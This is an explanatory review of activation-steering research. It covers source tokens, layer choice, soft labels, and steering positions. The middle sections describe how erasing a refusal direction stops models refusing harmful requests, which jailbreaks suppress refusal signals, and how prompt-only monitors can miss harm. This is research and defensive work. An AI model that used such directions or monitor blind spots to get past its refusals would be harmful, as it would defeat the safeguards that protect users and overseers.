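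The results depend heavily on whether the rule uses the maximum attention over prompts or the average. Suppose that the header start puts weights of 0.5 and 0.1 on the prefix in two prompts, and the newline puts 0.4 on it in both. The rule selects the header start, but averaging over the prompts would select the newline. When Davarmanesh and colleagues tried averaging, RFM's score on topophiles fell from 77.9% to 52.7%, and the overall average fell to 73.1%, though personas improved from 62.7% to 68.3%. If attention tracks how active a concept is, there is no obvious reason the most extreme prompt should be a better guide than the average, so the maximum may suit this benchmark partly by chance.

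The amount of information a head moves depends on both its attention weight and its OV part, which determines what the head writes. A head that puts weight 0.9 on the prefix and copies a concept component of length 0.1 adds a component of length 0.09 to the token. A head that puts weight 0.2 on the prefix but copies a component of length 1 adds one of length 0.2. The formula has one attention matrix per layer, so it does not count heads that copy the concept more heavily than other heads. A token can also receive the concept without attending to the prefix, as in the worked example with the full stop.

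The rule may work anyway because it compares tokens within a single layer, where the same heads write to all of them. If, in one head, the header start puts twice as much attention weight on a prefix token as the newline does, it receives twice as much of whatever the head copies from that token.

One alternative is to select the token whose vector changes most when the prefix is present. This method would count the prefix's effects on the token by any route, but it led to worse steering in Llama-3.1-8B. Davarmanesh and colleagues suggest that the changes include effects unrelated to the concept, such as those caused by the prefix moving all later tokens to new positions.

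### Soft labels

The usual extraction methods assign the label 1 to every prompt that contains the prefix and 0 to every other prompt. But a prefix about a fear of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore replaced each 1 with the selected token's total attention to the prefix in that prompt, and kept the 0 for prompts without the prefix.

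A small example shows why this can change the vector. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, one for the presence of any prefix and one for the strength of the concept. With the prefix, the question about fear gives (1, 3) and the question about the sky gives (1, 0). Without it, both give (0, 0). If the labels are 1 with the prefix and 0 without it, linear regression gives the weights (1, 0), which depend only on the prefix. Suppose the labels with the prefix are instead the token's attention to the prefix, which is 0.6 for the question about fear and 0 for the question about the sky. The regression then gives (0, 0.2), which points along the concept coordinate.

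In Llama-3.1-8B, soft labels raised RFM's average from 78.2% to 94.8% and linear regression's from 50.8% to 83.5%. RFM gained most on personas, from 62.7% to 93.6%, while its result on moods fell slightly, from 99.0% to 96.9%. The usual forms of mean differences and principal component analysis cannot use such graded labels.

The runs with soft labels used ten coefficients instead of six, which gave each question more chances to succeed. This does not explain the gain, because hard labels with the same ten coefficients still averaged about 78%. On topophiles, hard labels scored 78% with six coefficients and 73% with ten, even though extra coefficients cannot lower the score unless the answers change between runs. So repeating a run can apparently change a class score by about five points, which is more than the rule's small loss on fears.

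In the larger Llama models, soft labels did not always help:

| Model | Prompts per concept | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 400 | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,200 | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 400 | 74.7% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,200 | 72.1% | 85.9% |

Graded labels lowered the average in Llama-3.1-70B by more than ten points with 400 prompts and made almost no difference with 1,200. In Llama-3.3-70B, which is the same size, they helped with either number of prompts. Graded labels probably need more examples because the regression has to fit differences among the prefixed prompts as well as the difference between the two groups.

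### Enrichment scores across layers

Davarmanesh and colleagues also use attention to rank layers. For each head and each prefixed prompt, they add up the selected token's attention to the prefix. They then shuffle the token's attention weights among the earlier positions 500 times and count how often the prefix receives at least as much weight as it did originally. They call the attention significant if this happens in fewer than about 1% of the shuffles. A layer's enrichment score is the average number of significant results across its heads and prompts.

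Shuffling corrects for the length of the prefix. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 positions, 10 of them in the prefix, the prefix receives 20% of the attention before and after every shuffle, so the result is not significant. The shuffles exclude the token itself and the first token of the prompt, which tends to attract attention regardless of its content.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores are highest in layers 5 to 20 and close to zero in the first and last few layers. Fears, topophiles and moods have similar patterns across layers, while individual experts and personas differ more from one another. In Llama-3.3-70B, the high scores are mostly towards the earlier layers, but for topophiles and personas they fall into two separate groups, at layers 10 to 40 and 65 to 75. In Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, the high scores are towards the later layers. So no fixed range of layers would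 suit all these models, even if it were given as a fraction of depth.

The scores show where the selected token attends directly to the prefix, not necessarily where its vector contains the concept. Whatever a head copies at layer 15 normally stays in the residual stream, so the concept can be clearly readable at layer 30 even if the score there is near zero. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Abdelwahab and colleagues' probes for ambition were as accurate at the last layer as in the middle. A neutral prefix, such as a remark about the weather, might also attract significant attention. Comparing scores across layers also means comparing heads with different OV matrices.

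The ranking is still useful for steering. In a test on 25 concepts, steering the highest-scoring layers succeeded much more often than steering the same number of lowest-scoring layers.

### Harmfulness and refusal at neighbouring tokens

The template-token experiment measured how well each vector steers the model towards one intended concept. Studies of refusal show that the token a vector is taken from can also change which concept the vector represents.

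In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the template tokens after the user's instruction. In 13 chat models, erasing the resulting direction made the model stop refusing harmful requests. A later method, *COSMIC* (2025), chooses its vector by searching among those from every layer and the last five post-instruction tokens, which would give 160 candidates for a 32-layer model.

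Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two tokens as sources for steering vectors: the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token before the answer. The causal mask lets both tokens receive information from the whole instruction. They made the comparison after observing that chat models refuse harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the instruction are removed.

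Since models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, a mean-difference vector between the two groups could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two using harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they measured whether each of these exceptions was closer to the typical refused harmful request or to the typical accepted harmless one. At the last instruction token, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered was close to other harmful requests. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request was close to harmless ones.

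They also checked the other template tokens and three tokens before them. Only the last instruction token placed both kinds of exception on the correct side for harmfulness in all three models. The result therefore depends on a single position, and the token there varies because it is whatever word or punctuation mark ends the request. Averaging over many requests should remove most traces of particular words.

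The researchers acknowledge that grouping alone does not rule out another explanation, that the vectors at the last template token still represent harmfulness and the model might have misjudged the exceptions there. To test this, they computed a harmfulness vector at the last instruction token and a refusal vector at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1. Adding either vector makes the models refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate cannot be used to tell whether the vectors do different things.

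The reply-inversion test can, because it reverses the relation between harm and negative answers. The prompt states what the user wants, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A vector that only promotes words of refusal should push the answer towards "No", while a vector that makes a request look harmful should push it towards "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

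| Request | Without steering | With the harmfulness vector | With the refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

The harmfulness vector gives the stronger evidence. It makes the model refuse ordinary requests, but here it changes "No" to "Certainly", so it cannot merely be promoting words of refusal. The refusal vector leaves the answer about the cake unchanged, which would also happen if the vector had no effect. The bomb example is more informative because the refusal vector changes the answer there, away from the one that indicates harm.

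In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal vector may work at a shallow level, by promoting words that express refusal in context. The researcher expected a mixture of real refusals and answers similar to "No" if the model were not given an explicit choice between "No" and "Certainly". The name "refusal vector" may therefore overstate what the direction represents, since it partly encodes a way of starting a reply.

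The difference between the two tokens can help detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact, so Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies requests by the harmfulness signal alone. With Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness signal.

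The harmfulness direction also varies more with the type of harm than the refusal direction does. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) has since adapted the reply-inversion test to vectors for separate categories of harm. Other researchers now use this work to choose the source token. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) takes its refusal vectors from the post-instruction position because refusal is encoded there. For models that reason before they answer, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) extracts refusal vectors from both the end of the instruction and the end of the reasoning.

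### Vectors from the response

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the comparison to the tokens that the model writes. They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of response: benign answers to harmless requests ($B$), refusals of harmful requests ($R$), and harmful answers, which they obtained by erasing the refusal direction from the model ($H$). Apart from scaling to length 1, the two response vectors are

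$$v_{\text{harm}} = H - B, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = R - H.$$

They compared these with harmfulness and refusal vectors from the two prompt tokens that Zhao and colleagues used. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, all four vectors point in broadly similar directions. By layer 27, the two harmfulness vectors are still similar, as are the two refusal vectors, but the harmfulness vectors are nearly orthogonal to the refusal vectors. So the layer also affects whether the source token determines which concept a vector represents.

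In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, the harmfulness vector from the response at layer 27 has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the harmfulness vector from the prompt and 0.69 with the refusal vector from the response. The two vectors taken from the response are therefore much more similar than the two harmfulness vectors. A cosine of 0.69 between $H - B$ and $R - H$ means that the averages for benign answers ($B$), harmful answers ($H$) and refusals ($R$) lie roughly along a line, in that order. This could be because refusals often mention the harm they refuse to help with.

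Chua and colleagues report that harmfulness and refusal separate at response tokens in all five model families they tested, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.69 in Qwen. Their method selects slightly earlier layers in Qwen, 21 to 24, but this probably doesn't explain the conflict, because they describe the structure at those layers as similar.

In Llama-3.1-8B, successful jailbreak prompts that gave the model a persona activated the harmfulness direction at the prompt tokens but not the refusal direction. Those that paraphrased the request activated only the refusal direction, and those that disguised it as code activated neither. Once the model was writing its answer, the persona and paraphrase jailbreaks were close to ordinary harmful answers on both response directions, while the code jailbreaks had a weaker signal. A monitor that checks only the prompt tokens could therefore miss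 harm that becomes detectable a few tokens later.

Chua and colleagues describe this as the model recognising harmful content while generating it. A simpler explanation is that the response contains harmful words that the prompt avoided, and that these words can be read from the vectors. The response scores are also biased upward, because each response point comes from the token where its category scored highest. The paraphrased prompts activated the refusal vector at the last template token, yet the model complied, so a strong refusal signal at that token is not enough to make a model refuse.

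The response vectors show that the concepts are readable at response tokens, but Chua and colleagues used these vectors for fine-tuning, not steering. Their method trains the model so that harmful requests activate both directions at both prompt and response tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43% to 9%. Training at only the prompt tokens or only the response tokens lowered the rate by a similar amount, although the two versions worked best against different jailbreaks. Training at both produced the fewest refusals of harmless requests.

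## Adding a steering vector at different token positions

Researchers have to choose the token positions at which to add a steering vector. Davarmanesh and colleagues add it at every position, whichever source token it came from. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds it only at the last prompt token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) allows adding it either at all tokens or only at those the model generates.

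Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, compared four choices in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used mean-difference vectors for 100 concepts, always taken from the last prompt token. For each choice they set a maximum coefficient, the smallest value at which most answers became corrupted (nonsensical or highly repetitive):

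| Steered positions | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

In Gemma, adding the steering vector to the whole prompt with a coefficient of 5 ruins most answers, but the limit is 50 when the vector is added only at the last prompt token.

For each test prompt, Gao and colleagues computed how an instruction to express the concept changes the last token's vector. They then split the steering vector into a part along this change and a part orthogonal to it, and gradually shrank the orthogonal part. They report that at all four sets of positions, when more of the orthogonal part was left in, the concept appeared at lower coefficients, but the answers also broke down at lower coefficients.

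### Why coefficients are not comparable across positions

Later tokens read steered positions through attention, so the effect of a coefficient depends on how much attention those positions get. Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha r$ at every position in a set $S$, and a later token gives position $j$ the attention weight $A_j$. If the weights stay as they were, the head's output at the later token changes by

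$$\alpha \Big(\sum_{j \in S} A_j\Big) W_O W_V r.$$

Adding $\beta r$ at a single position $m$ changes it by $\beta A_m W_O W_V r$. The two changes are equal if

$$\beta = \alpha\, \frac{\sum_{j \in S} A_j}{A_m}.$$

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive this formula and give an example with two positions whose weights are 1/4 and 3/4. To match steering both positions with coefficient $\alpha$, steering only the first requires $4\alpha$, and steering only the second requires $1.33\alpha$. With ten equally weighted positions, steering only one would require $10\alpha$.

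The formula is exact only if $r$ does not change the attention weights. Zhu and Zhu show that the error is small when $r$ has little effect on the attention scores. They tested the formula in OLMo 3 7B by comparing steering at one position with weaker steering at 128 positions. Of the strengths they tried, the one the formula predicted gave the closest match on average. But attention weights differ between heads and between later tokens, so no single conversion factor works throughout a model.

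Attention also can't explain all of Gao and colleagues' limits. A vector added at the last prompt token stays in the residual stream from which the model predicts the first word of its answer, so part of its effect doesn't go through attention. The limit for steering all generated tokens is the same as for steering one prompt token, although an answer could have up to 32 tokens. This may be partly because there are few steered tokens to attend to early in an answer. Steering the whole prompt also changes the tokens that contain the question, which could make answers break down sooner.

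Studies also use different units for steering strength. *Steering Awareness* leaves its vectors at their original lengths by design, so a coefficient of 2 makes a larger change for a concept with a longer mean-difference vector. Zhu and Zhu scale every vector to length 1 and express its strength as a multiple of the average length of the residual-stream vectors at that layer.

### Matching an added prompt token

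Prompting adds new tokens, whereas steering changes the vectors of existing ones. Zhu and Zhu show that the two can have exactly the same effect for a single attention head, though their proof leaves out normalisation and position encoding.

Let $q$ be the query of a later token, and let each visible position $j$ have a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V h_j$. Before multiplication by $W_O$, the head's output is

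$$o = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. Call the last token of the original prompt $t$. Appending a prompt token $p$ adds $w_p v_p$ to the numerator and $w_p$ to the denominator. Steering instead replaces $h_t$ with $h_t + r$, which changes both the weight and the value of $t$:

$$w_t' = w_t \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot W_K r}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad v_t' = v_t + W_V r.$$

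The outputs match if the steered token contributes as much as $t$ and $p$ together. It is enough that

$$w_t' = w_t + w_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{w_t v_t + w_p v_p}{w_t + w_p}.$$

To get the value right, let $s = w_p/(w_t + w_p)$ and move the token's vector a fraction $s$ of the way towards the prompt token's, with $r = s(h_p - h_t)$. This usually gives the wrong weight. To correct the weight without changing the value, add a multiple of some vector $z$ for which $W_V z = 0$:

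$$r = s(h_p - h_t) + c z, \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,\ln\frac{w_t + w_p}{w_t} - s\, q \cdot W_K (h_p - h_t)}{q \cdot W_K z}.$$

The only requirement is that $q \cdot W_K z$ is nonzero, so that $z$ can affect the attention weight. There are usually many candidates for $z$. For example, if $W_V$ compresses 4,096 numbers to 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that values are single numbers and the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and a value of 0. Let $w_t = 1$, $v_t = 0$, $w_p = 3$ and $v_p = 8$. With the prompt token, the output is 24/8 = 3. Without it, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value of 6 to give the same output. If steering changed only the value to 6 and left the weight at 1, the output would be 6/5 = 1.2.

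### When the match breaks

The vector $r$ depends on the query $q$, and later tokens have different queries. Suppose $w_p$ falls from 3 to 1 for the next token and the other weights stay the same. The prompted output is then 8/6 = 1.33. To match it, the steered token would need a weight of 2 and a value of 4, but its value is still 6, so even with the correct weight the output would be 12/6 = 2.

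Zhu and Zhu prove that the match still holds after any change to the query that is orthogonal to both $k_p - k_t$ and $W_K r$. The first condition preserves the ratio of $w_p$ to $w_t$, and the second preserves the factor by which steering multiplies $w_t$. With keys of length 128, the query can therefore change freely in at least 126 dimensions. For other changes, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of matching queries.

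Longer prompts make the match more fragile, because each extra token can add another direction in which the query must not change. Steering more positions with the same $r$ has a similar effect, so it doesn't necessarily make steering more like prompting. In OLMo 3 7B, with its usual normalisation and position encoding, errors tended to rise with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens.

A layer also has many heads, which all take the same steered vector as input. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads and a two-coordinate vector $(x, y)$. In the first head, $x$ is the value and $y$ determines the attention weight; in the second, the roles are reversed. The target output for both heads is about −0.42. Either head can reach it separately, but making a coordinate strongly negative to lower the value in one head also reduces the attention weight in the other. The two outputs can be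 equal and negative only if $x = y$, and then neither can go below about −0.28, so no single $r$ works for both heads.

The heads don't always need to match exactly, because the layer sums their outputs and their errors may cancel. But the proof assumes the rest of the context stays fixed. In a real run, steering at one layer changes the queries, keys and values in later layers, so the result does not show that a steering vector can replace a prompt throughout a model.

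Researchers also don't usually construct steering vectors this way. Zhu and Zhu compared a vector fitted to match a safety prompt across all heads with the ordinary mean-difference vector for safety. The cosine similarity between the two was positive at every layer they evaluated. They call the vectors "highly correlated" in the main text but describe the alignment as only partial in the appendix, which is the safer reading.

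### Steering only the start of an answer

A prompt is only at the start of the context but can affect the whole answer. Zhu and Zhu tested whether brief steering can do the same. They used mean-difference vectors and compared steering only the last prompt token, steering five tokens starting from there, and steering throughout the answer. They tested OLMo 3 7B and 32B and Qwen3 1.7B and 14B on refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and giving the final answer to a maths problem in one of two formats.

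Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, with less loss of accuracy on general knowledge or maths questions. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but somewhat lower accuracy. Continuous steering gave the strongest control in some cases. Steering did better than a written instruction on safety and plain-text answers, while the instruction did well on sentiment, politeness and putting answers in a box.

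The comparison may be somewhat unfair to continuous steering, because Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths for additive steering, each ten times the previous one. If one was too weak for continuous steering and the next too strong, they would have missed a better strength in between.

The maths results are the most surprising, because the format matters only at the end, after the model has written out its reasoning. Changing the last prompt token can still have an effect that late in two ways. Later tokens can keep attending to the changed vectors, or the change can alter the first few words, which then influence the rest. For instance, once a model has written "Sorry", that word makes further refusal likely. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Giving an unsteered model the first words of a steered answer would help separate them.

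Other methods vary the coefficient from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of steering with a different strength at each token, and proposes choosing coefficients that bring the steered activations close to the prompted ones. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures each token's score $\rho$ along the desired direction. If $\rho$ is below a boundary $m$, the method adds $2\alpha(m - \rho)$ along that direction. With $m = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, a token at −1 moves by 4, a token at 0.9 moves by 0.2, and a token above 1 doesn't move.

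### Text and audio positions in a speech model

Much of the prompt in a speech-language model is audio. Steering at the audio positions might damage the recording's content, so Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Speech-Language Models*, tested steering with and without those positions. Their mean-difference vector contrasts instructions to transcribe recordings with instructions to do something else with the same recordings, such as summarise or translate them. They added the vector at one layer of Qwen2-Audio-7B and gave the model no written instruction.

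| Steered positions | Word error rate, LibriSpeech | Character error rate, CommonVoice |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 14.90% | 48.8% |
| Text and audio | 8.35% | 39.5% |

LibriSpeech is in English, and the CommonVoice figure is an average over five languages. The word error rate was 239.9% without steering and 196.7% with a random vector of the same length. (Error rates can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.) The transcription vector evidently left most of the speech content intact, even when added at the audio positions.

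Baroudi and colleagues chose the layer and coefficient before comparing the positions. If they chose them with all positions steered, as their description of the method suggests, the text-only version may have needed a larger coefficient, and the gap could partly reflect the total amount of steering. Steering also could not replace a written instruction in this model. Instructions alone gave a word error rate of 4.18%, and adding steering lowered it to 3.75%.

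### Heads that detect where a concept was added

Some models can report which position a researcher has steered. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of ten labelled words and either added a concept vector at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". The text was the same in both cases, and they scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier output as a clue.

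Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3-4B named the correct position in 54% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%. When nothing had changed, they correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of cases. The added vector was three to six times as long as the original vector. Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy for an ordinary concept would be lower.

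Random vectors of the same length led to correct answers in only 0–7% of cases, so the size of the change alone was not enough. This comparison is less fair than it looks, however, because nobody had selected the random vectors for being easy to locate. Putting the concept's name in the list without changing any vectors also led to low accuracy.

Two groups of heads largely determine the answer. The gate heads, 32 in the middle layers, influence whether the model names a position at all. Zou and colleagues patched the outputs of these heads at the last prompt token, choosing a separate set for each direction of the test:

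| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" after a concept is added | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Same, with gate outputs from an unchanged run | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Any position named when nothing is added | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Same, with gate outputs from a run with a concept | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

The router heads, one or two in a single later layer, help select the position. They attend mainly to the token just after the altered word, not to the word itself. That token is often "TOKEN", which introduces each item in the list.

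When Zou and colleagues forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word, Qwen named that word's position in 63% of cases, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. Gemma still named the original position in 28% of cases. They also combined gate outputs from a run with the concept at one position with router outputs from a run with the concept at another. The models named the position from the router run in 38–40% of cases and the position from the gate run in 3–5%.

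The models located some concepts much better than others, even at the same layer and steering strength. With ordered digits as labels, Qwen was correct on 48% of trials for a high-accuracy group of concepts and 1.7% for a low-accuracy group. Llama was correct on 69% and 21%, and Gemma on 84% and 18%.

To see why, Zou and colleagues examined how the added vectors changed gate heads' keys and values. A key change affects attention only through its component along the query, so even a large change has no effect if it is orthogonal to the query. The main component of the key changes was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the high-accuracy concepts, but the query's projection onto it was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. At the token after the altered word, the resulting change in the attention score was 1.8 to 5.3 times as large. The value changes also differed more in how well they lined up with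 the attention weights than in size.

Removing the five largest components of the value changes from the gate heads' outputs lowered accuracy on the high-accuracy concepts from 48% to 5% in Qwen and from 84% to 14% in Gemma. In Llama, accuracy fell only from 69% to 57%, so the model's ability must depend in large part on something else. Zou and colleagues did not change the alignment, so the evidence that better alignment makes a concept easier to locate is correlational.

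## Steering at different layers

When researchers add a steering vector at only one layer, they often choose the layer where a probe detects the concept best, but this may not be the best layer for steering. A model must represent a concept before anyone can strengthen it, and a probe can test for that. Steering also relies on later layers to use the concept, and fewer of these remain as depth increases. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that, in a Llama-8B chat model, steering at early layers had little effect, steering at layer 15 improved performance, and steering at some other layers reduced it below the unsteered baseline.

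### Probing peaks and steering peaks

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared probing and steering layer by layer in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5, three models that take text, audio and images as input. They collected 375 samples expressing anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness, with 25 per emotion in each medium. At every layer, they averaged the token vectors and trained linear probes to classify the emotion. The probing peak in Qwen is for transfer between media, where probes trained on audio or images classified text.

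For steering, they computed a new vector $v$ at each layer. They took the mean difference between emotional and neutral samples, removed the two directions along which all the samples vary most, and scaled the result to length 1. They then changed the residual stream by

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert v,$$

so with $\alpha = 0.12$ the added vector is 12% as long as the one already there. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the generated text expressed the target emotion, and the steering effect is the average change in this probability. Random directions of the same length served as a control.

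In Qwen, they steered each of the 28 layers separately towards joy, anger and sadness, but not calm or fear. With two strengths, 20 prompts and five random seeds, this produced 16,800 texts. The effect was close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. At the higher strength, the effect was largest at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). The table gives the combined peaks for each model.

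| Model | Layers | Probing peak | Steering peak | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count reading and steering as separate if the correlation between them was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. The peaks were at least that far apart in all three models, but no correlation was below 0.30. Layers with better probes therefore tended to steer somewhat better, even though the layer with the best probe was not the best layer for steering.

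The layer where probe accuracy peaks also means little if accuracy is nearly as high at the layers around it. In Qwen, probe accuracy had already reached 95% of its maximum at layer 20, where steering worked best. A researcher who chose the first layer with nearly maximal accuracy, instead of the layer with the maximum, would have found the best layer for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.957 at the layer used for steering and 0.960 at the best layer for probing, averaged over three concepts in a Qwen model. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers the three layers where probe accuracy rises fastest, regardless of where it peaks, though it describes this as a heuristic that has not been fully optimised.

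### The 26-fold gap

The best-known number from Wang and colleagues is that steering in the right place is about 26 times as strong as steering at the layer with the best probe. It comes from a smaller experiment in Qwen, with 30 prompts and joy as the only emotion:

| Steered layers | Change in joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
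| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The ratio of 26 compares steering four layers with steering layer 27 alone. Wang and colleagues argue that position matters more than the number of layers, because steering layer 18 alone has about 7 times the effect of steering layer 27. But steering all four layers has 3.6 times the effect of steering layer 18 alone, and that increase accounts for three quarters of the total difference of 0.528.

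Both single-layer intervals also include zero, so a ratio with layer 27 in the denominator is almost meaningless. The ratio would be about 4 if the true effect at layer 27 were 0.128, the top of its interval, and undefined if the effect were zero. The sweep is better evidence that layer 27 is a poor choice, because it used 100 texts for each combination of layer, emotion and strength.

Steering several layers can help even if the total strength stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, steered a small Qwen model towards concise answers. Dividing the vector's strength among several layers made the answers 18.6 characters shorter, on average, than applying all of it at one layer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering only the layer chosen by a probe changed probe results at that layer, but the change disappeared within a few layers and did not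 affect the output. Steering a range of layers did affect the output. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore chooses one layer for detection and five consecutive layers for steering, using a separate measure for each choice.

The result also depends heavily on the emotion. In texts from 150 prompts, scored by GPT-5.5, steering at four layers raised the joy score by 0.246 but the sadness and anger scores by only about 0.02 each.

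### Steering before the model commits to a word

Wang and colleagues estimate that steering in Qwen peaks at layer 19, and probe accuracy levels off at layer 20. To explain the peak, they used the logit lens to find the layer at which the name of the target emotion becomes a likely next token. Its median rank in the vocabulary stays around ten thousand through layer 22, then jumps to the top at layer 23. They propose that steering works best after the model has formed the concept but before it commits to a word, so a vector added at layer 27 would come too late.

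The order of these events is less certain than it looks, because elsewhere in the same paper the combined steering peak is at layer 18 for the weaker strength and layer 20 for the stronger one. A prediction that was fixed in advance put the peak within four layers of layer 23. A peak at layer 19 only just meets that prediction, and a peak at layer 18 would not.

The model's commitment to a word also cannot be absolute, because adding a large enough vector after the last layer can still change the most likely word. Layer 27 might need a larger coefficient than the two tested in the sweep. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified language model that most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak then fall as the coefficient grows, and that the position of the peak depends on the context. If the peak's position also depends on the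 layer, testing all layers at one strength can rank them wrongly. For example, at a strength of 0.12, a layer that works best at 0.1 could beat a layer that works best at 0.4, even if the second layer is better when each is tested at its best strength.

Wang and colleagues turned their explanation into a formula with two factors:

$$\text{effect}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\, p_\ell - \theta) \times \max(0,\, L - \ell - \tau).$$

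Here $p_\ell$ is probe accuracy at layer $\ell$, $L$ is the last layer, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds. The first factor requires the concept to be readable, and the second requires enough layers to follow. In an example with $L = 27$, $\theta = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0$, probe accuracy is 0.5 at layer 10, 0.7 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 27. The products are 0.1 × 17 = 1.7, 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 and 0.35 × 0 = 0, so layer 20 is the best of the three, although probe accuracy is highest at layer 27.

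They chose $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each model. The formula then gave layer 20 for Qwen, which matches the measured peak, and layer 16 for Phi-4, where the measured peak is at 15. These successes are weak evidence for the formula, because it has two adjustable numbers and only one peak to match per model. The failure in MiniCPM is more informative, because the formula gave layer 10 instead of 19 even with $\theta$ and $\tau$ chosen for that model.

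Wang and colleagues suggest that the formula lacks a third factor, a minimum depth below which steering does not work. Another possibility is that MiniCPM has no meaningful peak. Steering it towards joy at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 raised joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, even though layers 18 and 22 are close to the supposed peak at layer 19.

### When readability does find a good layer

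A different measure of readability works much better. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, project the training examples onto the line through the averages of the two groups, then divide the distance between the averages by the typical spread within a group:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}.$$

If two groups have averages of 1 and −1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.65, $d'$ is about 3.1. Unlike accuracy or AUC, $d'$ has no maximum. For two bell curves of equal width, $d' = 3$ corresponds to an AUC of 0.983 and $d' = 5$ to 0.9998, so $d'$ can still differ clearly between layers when AUC has almost stopped changing.

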